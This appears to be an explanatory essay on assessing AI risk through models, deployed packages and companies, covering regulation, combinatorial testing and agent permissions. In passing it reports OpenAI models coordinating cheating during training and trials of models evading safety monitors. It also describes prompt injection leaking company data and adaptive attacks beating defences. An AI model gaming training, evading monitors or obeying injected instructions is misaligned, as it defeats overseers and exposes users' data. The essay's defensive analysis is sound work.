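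Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into opening a malicious link or file. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The malicious part is the web page or the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, a propagandist producing disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts did 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy.

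They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so models should refuse to make them. Their original list also included sexual images of adults made without consent, but they withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person consented.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting. O'Keefe thinks blanket statements that rule out either are unhelpful.

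The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly describe what harm depends on, while O'Keefe describes where to act. The harm a car does depends on the driver, the road and the weather, but it still makes sense for the factory to fit good brakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also say training models to refuse some requests is useful.

The phishing example is out of date in one respect, because it assumes a model that receives one request and returns one text. An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, might build the web page, write the email and collect the passwords. It would then have enough information about the whole scheme to refuse. Attackers can still hide a scheme by dividing the work, as the spies who used Claude in 2025 did. The premise holds for most misuse, but how much a model can do about its surroundings depends on how much information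 it has about them.

### What tests of the model alone miss

Evaluators could reply that they seldom test a bare model. They give it tools and a scaffold, try to get its best performance, and treat the result as a ceiling. They want to know the highest risk the model poses in any configuration that people will use. If a model fails at a task with the best tools available, it will probably fail with worse ones, so one well-equipped test can cover thousands of packages.

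This is a good way to test, but it already tests the package. The ceiling holds only until somebody builds a better scaffold or connects something the evaluators left out. It is also a ceiling on ability, and many failures have other causes, such as overly broad permissions. There is also no single worst configuration to try, because the same scaffold can make one model's answers less safe and another's slightly safer.

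Car engineers have had similar trouble assessing parts before they know how the parts will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that a vehicle safety standard allows engineers to analyse such a part as a "safety element out of context". One of the three advised on an analysis of this kind for an electric motor. A car might have a motor for each wheel, a motor for each front wheel and one at the back, or motors for the rear wheels only. Covering all these arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

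### The dispute over pretraining loss

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how much an early measurement can show about a model. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts new text after the first stage. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token of a text with n tokens, then

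loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that methods of building AI other than pretraining mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross a limit until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made a wider call for shared standards.

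Pachocki also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, measured on text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

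| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

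However, Kaplan's OpenAI examples come from an unusual period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training. Now that loss is falling quickly again, a limit would probably restrain companies more than these examples suggest.

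Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers more recent models. It fits a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its perplexity and release date, using 19 open-weight models (models anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. This was about 52% of the overall rate for the best open-weight models, which improved by 13.3 points a year, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

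If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure this is true of them, especially if they respond by putting more effort into later training, in which case the limit would presumably slow them less.

Companies could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens in ordinary text, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would probably notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods and save them until the limit was relaxed. They still favour a limit as one measure among several, because it would slow development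 now.

The gains in these figures came mostly from further training, and none of the figures directly measures what tools add to a model. Testing o3 itself would have shown that it was more capable than GPT-4o. The figures are therefore evidence against relying on tests of an unfinished model, but only weak evidence against testing finished ones.

Thinking time is a partial exception. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that models like o1 do better on many tasks with more computing power and time per question. Whoever runs the model can change both amounts, so some of o1's score is due to the package.

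Kaplan describes loss as giving "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss is therefore a good reason to examine a model closely, as a high instability score is for a chemical, but a high loss doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities. Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after all training, trials in which a model tries to evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Only the capability score is mainly about the model. Whether a model can evade a monitor also depends on the monitor, and the speed of research depends on a company's staff, computers and tools.

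### Can anyone test packages in time?

Regulators need rules they can apply before harm occurs, and such rules are easier to write for models than for packages. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that the computing power used to train a model is relatively easy to define, measure and verify. It also correlates strongly with ability among models of the same type. A threshold that covers only the most expensive models automatically exempts smaller developers. There is no comparable measure for packages, and a customer can change a package in a minute by giving an AI system access to another folder.

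But a threshold that is easy to measure can still miss capable models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, which did better than many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold. Faisal reports an Anthropic co-founder's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 also fell below it, including some that advanced the state of the art.

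The amount of computing used to train a model is also becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether developers should include failed training runs or the generation of artificial training data.

Some risk researchers already study the package. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts. It focuses on AI systems, including tools, scaffolding and interfaces, because most efforts to model risk would assess the system as a whole.

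They also acknowledge that the methods are not ready. Classical risk assessment depends on engineers being able to list most of the ways something may fail, as they can for a reactor or an aircraft. A language model is used in open-ended settings, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and its errors can look like good answers. In one method that Jackson and colleagues review, assessors list a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can act on and the areas of life it could affect. They then ask which of these might be a bottleneck and how the items interact.

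Whether assessors can test a package before it is used depends largely on who is building it. A bank that plans to connect a model to its payment system knows what it is connecting and can test the result before switching it on, but no one can do this for packages that strangers will build next year.

### Packages that assemble themselves

Unlike a tank or a chemical, an AI agent can add to its own package. It can write a tool, as the newest models did in the British hacking tests, or find and install one. After an assessor approves a package, it may therefore gain components that no person chose.

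Agents can also bring in other agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe standard protocols that help agents communicate and find one another's skills. They expect that agents may also be able to buy skills they lack. In their example, none of four agents can produce a financial report alone, so one divides up the work, a second searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them.

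They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of many limited agents. It could emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced better software for distributing the work, and it might not be obvious when it had arrived. They suggest watching for networks that, across many subjects, routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the related argument that agents which each follow the rules may still be unsafe together because of how they influence and reward one another.

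The patchwork is a hypothesis about the future, and one reason for it has weakened. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that single agents could not complete long tasks. A year later, one model could break into a hardened test network by itself. As single models improve, a patchwork adds less to what they can do alone. The economic argument has held up better, since companies will often prefer a cheap specialised agent to an expensive general one. Tomašev and colleagues also want developers to keep making each agent safe.

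A list of an agent's current tools is less useful if the agent can add to them. An assessor can partly correct for this by counting the ability to add components as one of the components. If an agent may install software, spend money or hire other agents, its package is open-ended, and testing it with its current tools will reveal little about its limits. Without any of these permissions, its package stays roughly what its owner gave it, as long as the restrictions hold.

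Tomašev and colleagues would restrict whole groups of agents by keeping them in a controlled market, away from the open internet, and having people check their actions before they affect the real world. This would make the agents safer but also slower and less useful.

Self-assembly also strengthens the case for testing models. If a model can find or write whatever its package lacks, then its ability and permissions largely determine what the package can do. When an agent is very capable and has broad permissions, an assessor may learn more from testing the model than from examining its current tools.

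### One model in thousands of packages

Thousands of companies may build packages around the same model, and any fault in the model is then present in every package. Engineers use the term "common mode failure" when several systems fail in the same way at the same time, for instance because they share a software design, as the two guidance units on Ariane 5 did.

Suppose 5,000 companies use a model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure this year. The expected number of failures is five. If the failures are independent, there will almost always be between one and ten. If they all come from a single flaw in the model, there is a 99.9% chance of none and a 0.1% chance of 5,000 at once. Testing any one package would show the same 1 in 1,000 risk either way, just as a mortgage file looked the same whether or not other borrowers were likely to default at the same time.

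Shared faults also make model tests good value. If a test of the model costs $1 million and a test of one package costs $20,000, the price of the model test would pay for testing 50 packages, but the model test benefits all 5,000. To reduce total risk by as much, the package tests would have to reduce the risk per package by an average of 100 times as much as the model test does. This is plausible for packages that control bank payments or power stations, but not for packages that draft newsletters. The claim that package tests do more for the same effort is therefore probably true only for a small number of dangerous packages.

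McDermid and colleagues want to combine assessment of a model's general capabilities, which they call "upstream", with assessment of a system in its actual use, which they call "downstream". For example, a company that adapts a language model to plan voyages for crewless ships could use the developer's findings about the model's limits in its own safety analysis.

Developers could also learn from downstream engineers, who are used to looking for one fault that disables several protections. For example, if a developer uses the same model to answer requests and to check the answers, a single blind spot may defeat both safeguards. But downstream analysis requires knowledge of the design, and AI companies usually tell their customers little about how their models work.

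### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards, train the model further and attach any tools. Nobody can take the copies back, so the developer controls the danger only until release. An open-weight model therefore needs thorough testing before release, whatever happens later to the packages that include it.

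The developer has to test the model without knowing what people will attach to it. The best available method is probably to test it with the strongest tools and further training the developer can manage, and then leave a margin for improvement. Ivanov's results suggest the margin should be generous. Models with the same perplexity gained about seven points a year, and people who have the weights could make some of those gains themselves. This evidence is only suggestive, because Ivanov compared different models rather than following one model as people improved it.

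Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technology. With colleagues, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk in the creation of sexual images without consent. The judgement about software dates from early 2024 and needs reassessing, because models have since become far better at hacking. The method is still useful, but it requires assessors to look beyond the model, because marginal risk depends on what attackers already have and how well their targets can defend themselves.

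### Assessing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the rules on the company that develops the models. Their rules would apply to any developer that spent more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power, which they expect would cover five to ten American firms. OpenAI would have been covered when it released o1-mini, however little computing power the model took to train. They also warn that rules for particular uses can be as burdensome as rules for models, because the cost of complying discourages people from adopting AI. They would still leave some room for both kinds of rule.

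An inspector with access to a whole company could check things that tests of a model or a customer's package would miss, such as how the company protects secret training methods and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. She could also examine packages that exist only inside the company, such as the shared infrastructure that OpenAI's models used to coordinate cheating during training.

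The US government is considering an industry body to supervise companies that develop the most advanced AI. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes proposals under which the body's rules would legally bind all such developers. The body would enforce the rules itself, and members could appeal to a government agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control the body or that its rules would be stifling.

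Supervising developers would miss many dangerous packages. It would have given no one a reason to inspect Binance, which is not an AI developer, or to notice a small firm that connects a downloaded model to something dangerous. Even at OpenAI or Anthropic, an inspector could not examine everything, so she would still have to decide which models to test, and with which tools, data and permissions.

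## Defining a package and choosing which ones to test

An inspector has to decide what a package includes before testing it. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. It also notes that a filter which blocks questions about biological weapons may count as part of the system or as an outside control on it, depending on where one sets the system's boundary.

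Researchers have usually defined the package narrowly. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI meets ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. Of these, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% assessed its output, and 25.4% assessed how people interact with the output (some measures assessed more than one). Few covered interactions between components. The database search ended in August 2023, before AI agents were common, so newer measures may differ.

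### Where an office assistant ends

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant made of a language model, an email account, the company's files, a tool for running code and access to the web. These five are clearly part of the package, but it is less clear whether to include the staff, the software that monitors the assistant, and other firms' agents that send it messages.

A reasonable rule is to include in the package anything that could plausibly change enough to alter the decision. Suppose the company will accept a 1% chance per year of a serious leak. If the risk is 0.4% with monitoring and 3% without, the package has to include monitoring. If a different calendar program would move the risk from 0.40% to 0.41%, the assessor can ignore the calendar. She won't know these numbers in advance, but a rough guess is often enough to decide what to include.

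By this rule, a package should include the types of people who will use it, but not particular individuals. An assistant that is safe with a careful accountant may be unsafe with a new employee who accepts whatever it proposes, or with one who wants to steal. Boeing's safety case for the 737 MAX similarly depended on what kind of pilots flew it.

The package should also include monitoring, but the assessor should report the risk both with and without it. Monitors sometimes fail, and staff sometimes switch them off. The difference between the two figures shows how much the company relies on monitoring.

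It is harder to decide whether other firms' agents belong in the package. They can change the risk, but the company can't inspect them or stop their owners from altering them. The best answer is probably to leave the agents out of the package but include the channel they use. The assessor can then test the assistant with stand-ins that send it messages, some of them hostile. Such a test would have been enough for Ariane 5, because its engineers knew its trajectory. Nobody can list everything another firm's agent might send, so the assessor should record which kinds of message she tried.

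She also needs to record the model version, tools, permissions, data, instructions, types of user and monitoring. Without this record, nobody can tell whether the assistant the company runs in June is the one she tested in March.

### The units that laws use

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. A system's risk category depends largely on its purpose. The office assistant would probably escape the strictest rules if it only drafted letters, but would probably count as high-risk if the company used it to rank job applicants. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a company which repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, including managing the system's risks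 and testing it for its purpose. The Act therefore regulates the technology together with its use, as a catch-all export control does.

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. In a June press release, *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament announced a vote for measures to simplify compliance. Mills gives 2 December 2027 as the new deadline for most high-risk systems.

In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, and says its safety chapter is only for providers of the most advanced models. That chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to models "and not AI systems", but it counts a model combined with different tools as a version of that model. Developers who sign the code must at least match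 relevant attackers' ability to get dangerous work out of the model. They must also test it with scaffolds and tools like those they expect people to use, including ones they know people already connect to similar models.

Signatories must update their report to the regulator if new tools, more computing power per task or new uses seriously undermine their reasons for accepting the risk. A developer that deliberately makes such a change to a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The code covers much of the package, but its legal unit is still the model.

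The code leaves some important choices to developers. For model theft, it describes one kind of attacker precisely, as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It gives no such figures for the attackers whose skills the tests must match. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts do not agree on what it is.

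The American state laws focus more on the model alone. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later training. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended that state's RAISE Act, uses the same definition. In both laws, deploying a model includes making it available for "combination with other software", but neither explicitly requires developers to test such combinations. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for judging whether their models could cause a catastrophe. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model, and their framework sets out how they decide which modifications are substantial. A developer must therefore carry out any tool tests it writes into its framework, but it could choose not to include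 any.

Both laws also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This makes sense when the harm would have happened without the model. It is harder to apply when an attack needs both a model and an ordinary hacking tool, because there is no clear way to divide responsibility for the result between them. Neither law's list of definitions includes "materially", so a court may have to decide what it means.

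| Rule | Unit | Must developers test with tools? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | System and its purpose | Yes, if the system includes them | Most duties start in December 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Model, including versions with tools | Yes, to match attackers and expected use | Voluntary, but the Act's rules on models already apply |
| California SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶ calculations | Only if the developer's framework requires it | In force |
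| New York RAISE Act | Model above 10²⁶ calculations | Only if the developer's framework requires it | Enforcement starts in January 2027 |

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on models in August 2026, a year after those rules took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The New York date comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

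### What the companies promise

Several companies have promised to test with the tools an attacker would have. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 aims to measure what the attackers OpenAI worries about could get from a model, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 committed it to testing models without safety training and to considering what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, further training and expert prompts. Meta's 2025 framework also takes account of the tools a particular attacker might use. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has the slightly different aim of adding scaffolds so that tests reflect the systems people will probably build.

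A framework's wording matters because California and New York can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to tell what a company had committed to, and a promise to consider an attacker's scaffold has the same weakness. The scores describe written promises, so a company may test more thoroughly than its score suggests.

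The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives some evidence about practice by comparing the EU code's rule with what eight companies reported. Its examples include flexible limits on processing in hacking tests and, in some tests related to weapons of mass destruction, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

These promises mostly concern attackers who bring their own tools. With the office assistant, the victim supplies the tools, so the company that runs the assistant has to do much of the testing.

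### Thirteen tests instead of 1,024

Suppose the assistant has ten on/off options: reading email, sending email, reading company files, changing company files, running code, browsing the web, exchanging messages with other firms' agents, remembering earlier sessions, monitoring, and human approval before each action. These allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. Testing one a day, it would take nearly three years to cover them all.

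Software engineers have a way to reduce the number, which researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have studied and promoted. They choose tests so that every setting of every small group of options appears at least once. For example, four tests cover every setting of every *pair* among three options:

| Test | Read email | Run code | Browse web |
|---|---|---|---|
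| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. But no test has all three options on, so these tests would miss a danger that needs all three, as gunpowder needs its three ingredients.

Covering every group of three options takes more tests, but not many. Ten on-off options form 120 groups of three, and each group has eight possible settings, for a total of 960. Each test puts every group into one setting, so it covers 120 of the 960. At least eight tests are therefore needed, and NIST's researchers show that 13 well-chosen tests are enough.

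This is useful only if most faults depend on few options. In 2004 Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo published figures on how many conditions had to coincide to trigger failures in several kinds of software:

| Software | One condition | Two or fewer | Three or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% |
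| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% |

No failure in these four sets needed more than six conditions. The figures may somewhat understate how many conditions a failure can need, because a fault that needs six at once rarely causes a failure, and people can count only the faults they find. The figures also come from ordinary programs, which usually do the same thing every time. A language model may not, so each configuration needs repeated runs. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

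### Attackers don't sample

A more serious objection is that an attacker looks for the worst case. Four on/off options have 16 possible combinations of settings, and 13 tests can cover at most 13 of them. If a danger depends on one particular combination of four settings, the tests may well miss it, but an attacker who keeps trying can find it.

There is good evidence that searching makes a difference. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of 12 defences meant to stop people from tricking language models. Most of these defences had originally been reported to let almost no attacks succeed. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

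How much this matters for choosing configurations depends on who controls the options. The company, not a stranger who emails its assistant, decides whether the assistant can browse the web. So the 13 tests are a sensible way to cover the company's own choices, as long as skilled testers then search for the worst messages an outsider could send in each configuration. With an open-weight model, the attacker also controls the options, so testing a sample of configurations is much less reassuring. It would be better to spend most of the effort searching for the most dangerous package.

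### Standard partners from drug testing

Drug companies also face too many combinations to test them all. A thousand drugs form almost 500,000 pairs, and some pairs are deadly. Terfenadine was a popular allergy drug that most people took safely because an enzyme called CYP3A4 quickly broke it down. Ketoconazole, an antifungal drug, blocks that enzyme. In patients who took both, terfenadine could build up and cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances. Terfenadine left the US market in the late 1990s.

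Many interactions depend on a small number of enzymes like this one, so drug companies can test a new drug with standard drugs that each represent a whole class. To find out whether other drugs might raise the new drug's level in the blood, they give it to volunteers together with a strong blocker of the relevant enzyme, such as itraconazole for CYP3A4. If the level hardly changes, weaker blockers of the same enzyme are unlikely to change it much either. To find out whether the new drug itself blocks CYP3A4, they give it with midazolam, a sedative that the enzyme breaks down. Regulators class the new drug as a strong blocker if it raises exposure to midazolam at least fivefold.

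AI evaluators could similarly connect every new model to the same standard inbox, browser and computer for running code, and compare the results. However, in the drug method, a strong blocker can stand for weaker ones only because the mechanism is known. Nobody has a comparable ranking of AI tools, and the scaffolds in Gringras's study affected different models differently.

Standard partners also cover only classes that somebody has thought of. Around 1989, researchers discovered by accident that grapefruit juice can greatly raise the level of some drugs. They had used it to hide the taste of alcohol in a study of alcohol and a blood pressure drug.

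### Combinations that nobody may use

An organisation can also forbid a dangerous combination without testing it. Banks and accountants have long done this through separation of duties, which prevents any one person from controlling every step of a transaction. For example, an employee who orders a payment may not also approve it, though each job is ordinary by itself. Unlike a list of individual hazardous chemicals, this rule restricts a combination.

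The British bank Barings ignored the rule of separating trading from record-keeping in Singapore. Nick Leeson ran both trading and settlement, including the trading records, so he could hide his losses in an account numbered 88888. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors warned that he could have his trades recorded as he wished and recommended dividing the two roles, but the bank did not do so in time. His accumulated losses grew from about £208 million at the end of 1994 to £827 million by late February 1995, and Barings collapsed.

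The auditors only needed to see that Leeson held both jobs to identify the risk, without predicting what he would trade or suspecting him of dishonesty. A rule against one person holding both jobs is therefore easy to check, although the Barings case shows that somebody also has to enforce it.

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison proposed a similar rule for AI agents. He warned of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send information out. The danger comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The model may follow them because it cannot reliably distinguish them from its owner's. An agent with all three properties can then find private data and send it to the attacker. The same month, the security firm Aim Security disclosed that a single email could have made Microsoft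 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak company data without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

Meta extended the idea in its "Agents Rule of Two" of October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy text.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

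Under Meta's rule, if an agent needs all three properties, a person should supervise it or the company should have some other reliable check. The rule covers more than data theft, since an agent that obeys a stranger could also delete files. Willison welcomed the rule but objected that an agent with only the first and third properties could still do harm.

### The rule applied to the assistant

The office assistant breaks Meta's rule with its email account alone, because the inbox contains private messages and messages from strangers, and the assistant can send replies. An assessor who listed "email" as one component would easily miss this, so she should list reading and sending separately, as the ten options do.

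Half of the 1,024 configurations have no human approval. The assistant can receive outside text through email, the web or other firms' agents. It has access to private or sensitive material when it reads email or uses company files. It can affect the world by sending email, changing files, messaging agents or browsing, since a request for a web page can carry information out. Assuming that any code runs on an isolated computer, 384 of the 512 configurations without approval have all three properties, so the rule would forbid three quarters of them.

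The company could still build a useful assistant by giving it separate modes. In one, it reads email and files and drafts replies, but a person sends them. In another, it browses the web with no access to anything private. In a third, it edits company documents and cannot see email or the web. Staff would lose some convenience, because the assistant could no longer read a customer's complaint, look up the order and answer by itself.

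All 512 configurations with human approval pass the rule, so the rule relies heavily on the person approving the drafts. Someone who sees 200 harmless drafts a day may stop reading them carefully. If so, the company has moved the risk from the model to an employee, whose attention it should test with realistic bad drafts.

The rule also depends on labelling the sources correctly. Shared folders usually contain files from customers and suppliers, so the third mode, which is supposed to use only the company's own documents, is less safe than it looks. An instruction hidden in one of these files would reach the assistant as if a colleague had written it. Memory causes a similar problem because text the assistant read on the web yesterday may still influence it today. Before relying on the rule, the company would have to trace where its files came from and clear the assistant's memory between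 modes.

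## Testing a package and tracing its risk

A company can use a rule like Meta's to discard dangerous configurations, but it still has to test the ones it keeps, because some may cause harm. If one fails the test, evaluators can find out which part to change by running the whole package, then running it again with parts removed or replaced.

### Four versions of one package

Suppose evaluators want to know how often an AI agent can break into a practice network. They have an old model and a new one, and a set of hacking tools that they can connect or leave out. They run each of the four combinations 100 times. These success rates are invented:

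| | No tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 5% |
| New model | 6% | 40% |

The interaction effect is 31 percentage points (40 − 5 − 6 + 2). An evaluator who had tested each change separately would have expected the tools to add 3 points and the new model to add 4 to the 2% baseline, for a total of 9%. Multiplying the two effects instead would have given her only 15%.

Luck affects all four rates. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance. For this interaction effect it is

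√[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 100] ≈ 0.06

or 6 points, so the true effect is probably between about 19 and 43 points. Halving the error would take four times as many runs. About two thirds of the uncertainty, measured as variance, comes from the package with both parts, so extra runs are most useful there.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the practice network is typical. If all the successes exploit one flaw in that network, the evaluators have learned much more about that flaw than about other networks.

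### Credit is a poor guide to restrictions

The two changes together raise the success rate by 38 points. The share attributed to the new model depends on which change comes first. Adding the model before the tools raises the rate by 4 points, from 2% to 6%, while adding it after the tools raises the rate by 35, from 5% to 40%, for an average of 19.5. Adding the tools raises the rate by 3 points if they come first and 34 if they come second, for an average of 18.5. Economists call these averages Shapley values, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them as a fair way to divide what a group achieves together.

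The model's one-point lead is meaningless because its standard error is about 3 points. With two parts, the gap between the credits always equals the gap between the results for the two packages that have only one of the changes, here 6% and 5%.

The credits also don't measure what a restriction would achieve. Withholding the new model would leave a success rate of 5%, not the 20.5% that subtracting its 19.5-point credit would suggest. Withholding the tools instead would leave 6%. Either restriction alone achieves nearly all of the possible reduction, and adding the other lowers the success rate by only 3 or 4 more points.

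To choose between them, she needs to know how easily attackers could replace the missing part. Suppose 90% of them could download equivalent tools, but only 20% could get an equally good model elsewhere. Withholding the tools would then lower the average success rate from 40% to 36.6%, while withholding the model would lower it to 12%. For an office assistant, withholding the tools may work better, because the company can disconnect the assistant's email account in a minute and an outsider can't reconnect it.

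She also needs to know how many attempts an attacker can make. With the old model and the tools, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A restriction that cuts the success rate per attempt to 5% is therefore much more useful if failed attempts trigger an alarm.

Removing parts one at a time can mislead evaluators when the parts are interchangeable. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time with either or both of two search tools, but 6% with neither. Removing either tool alone changes nothing, so an evaluator might conclude that neither matters. Averaging each tool's effect over both orders of adding them would credit each with 17 points. Evaluators can check how parts interact by adding up the effects of removing each one. In the hacking example, these effects total 69 points, far more than the 38-point rise, which is a sign that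 the parts are complements. They total zero for the search tools, a sign of substitutes.

Testing a package and tracing its risk both get harder as the number of parts grows. With ten parts, evaluators would have to group them or try only a sample of the possible orders.

### People as part of the package

In the hacking example, the agent works alone. When a person does part of the work, the result also depends on that person's skill, so evaluators need to test people with and without the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All could use the internet. Of the 153, 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had no AI.

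The participants worked separately for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that represented the process of producing a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so the trial found no significant uplift from AI.

That is a weaker result than finding no uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

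Other measurements suggest a small benefit from AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this pooled analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

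The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Among participants with AI, those who used it more did no better at the cell task.

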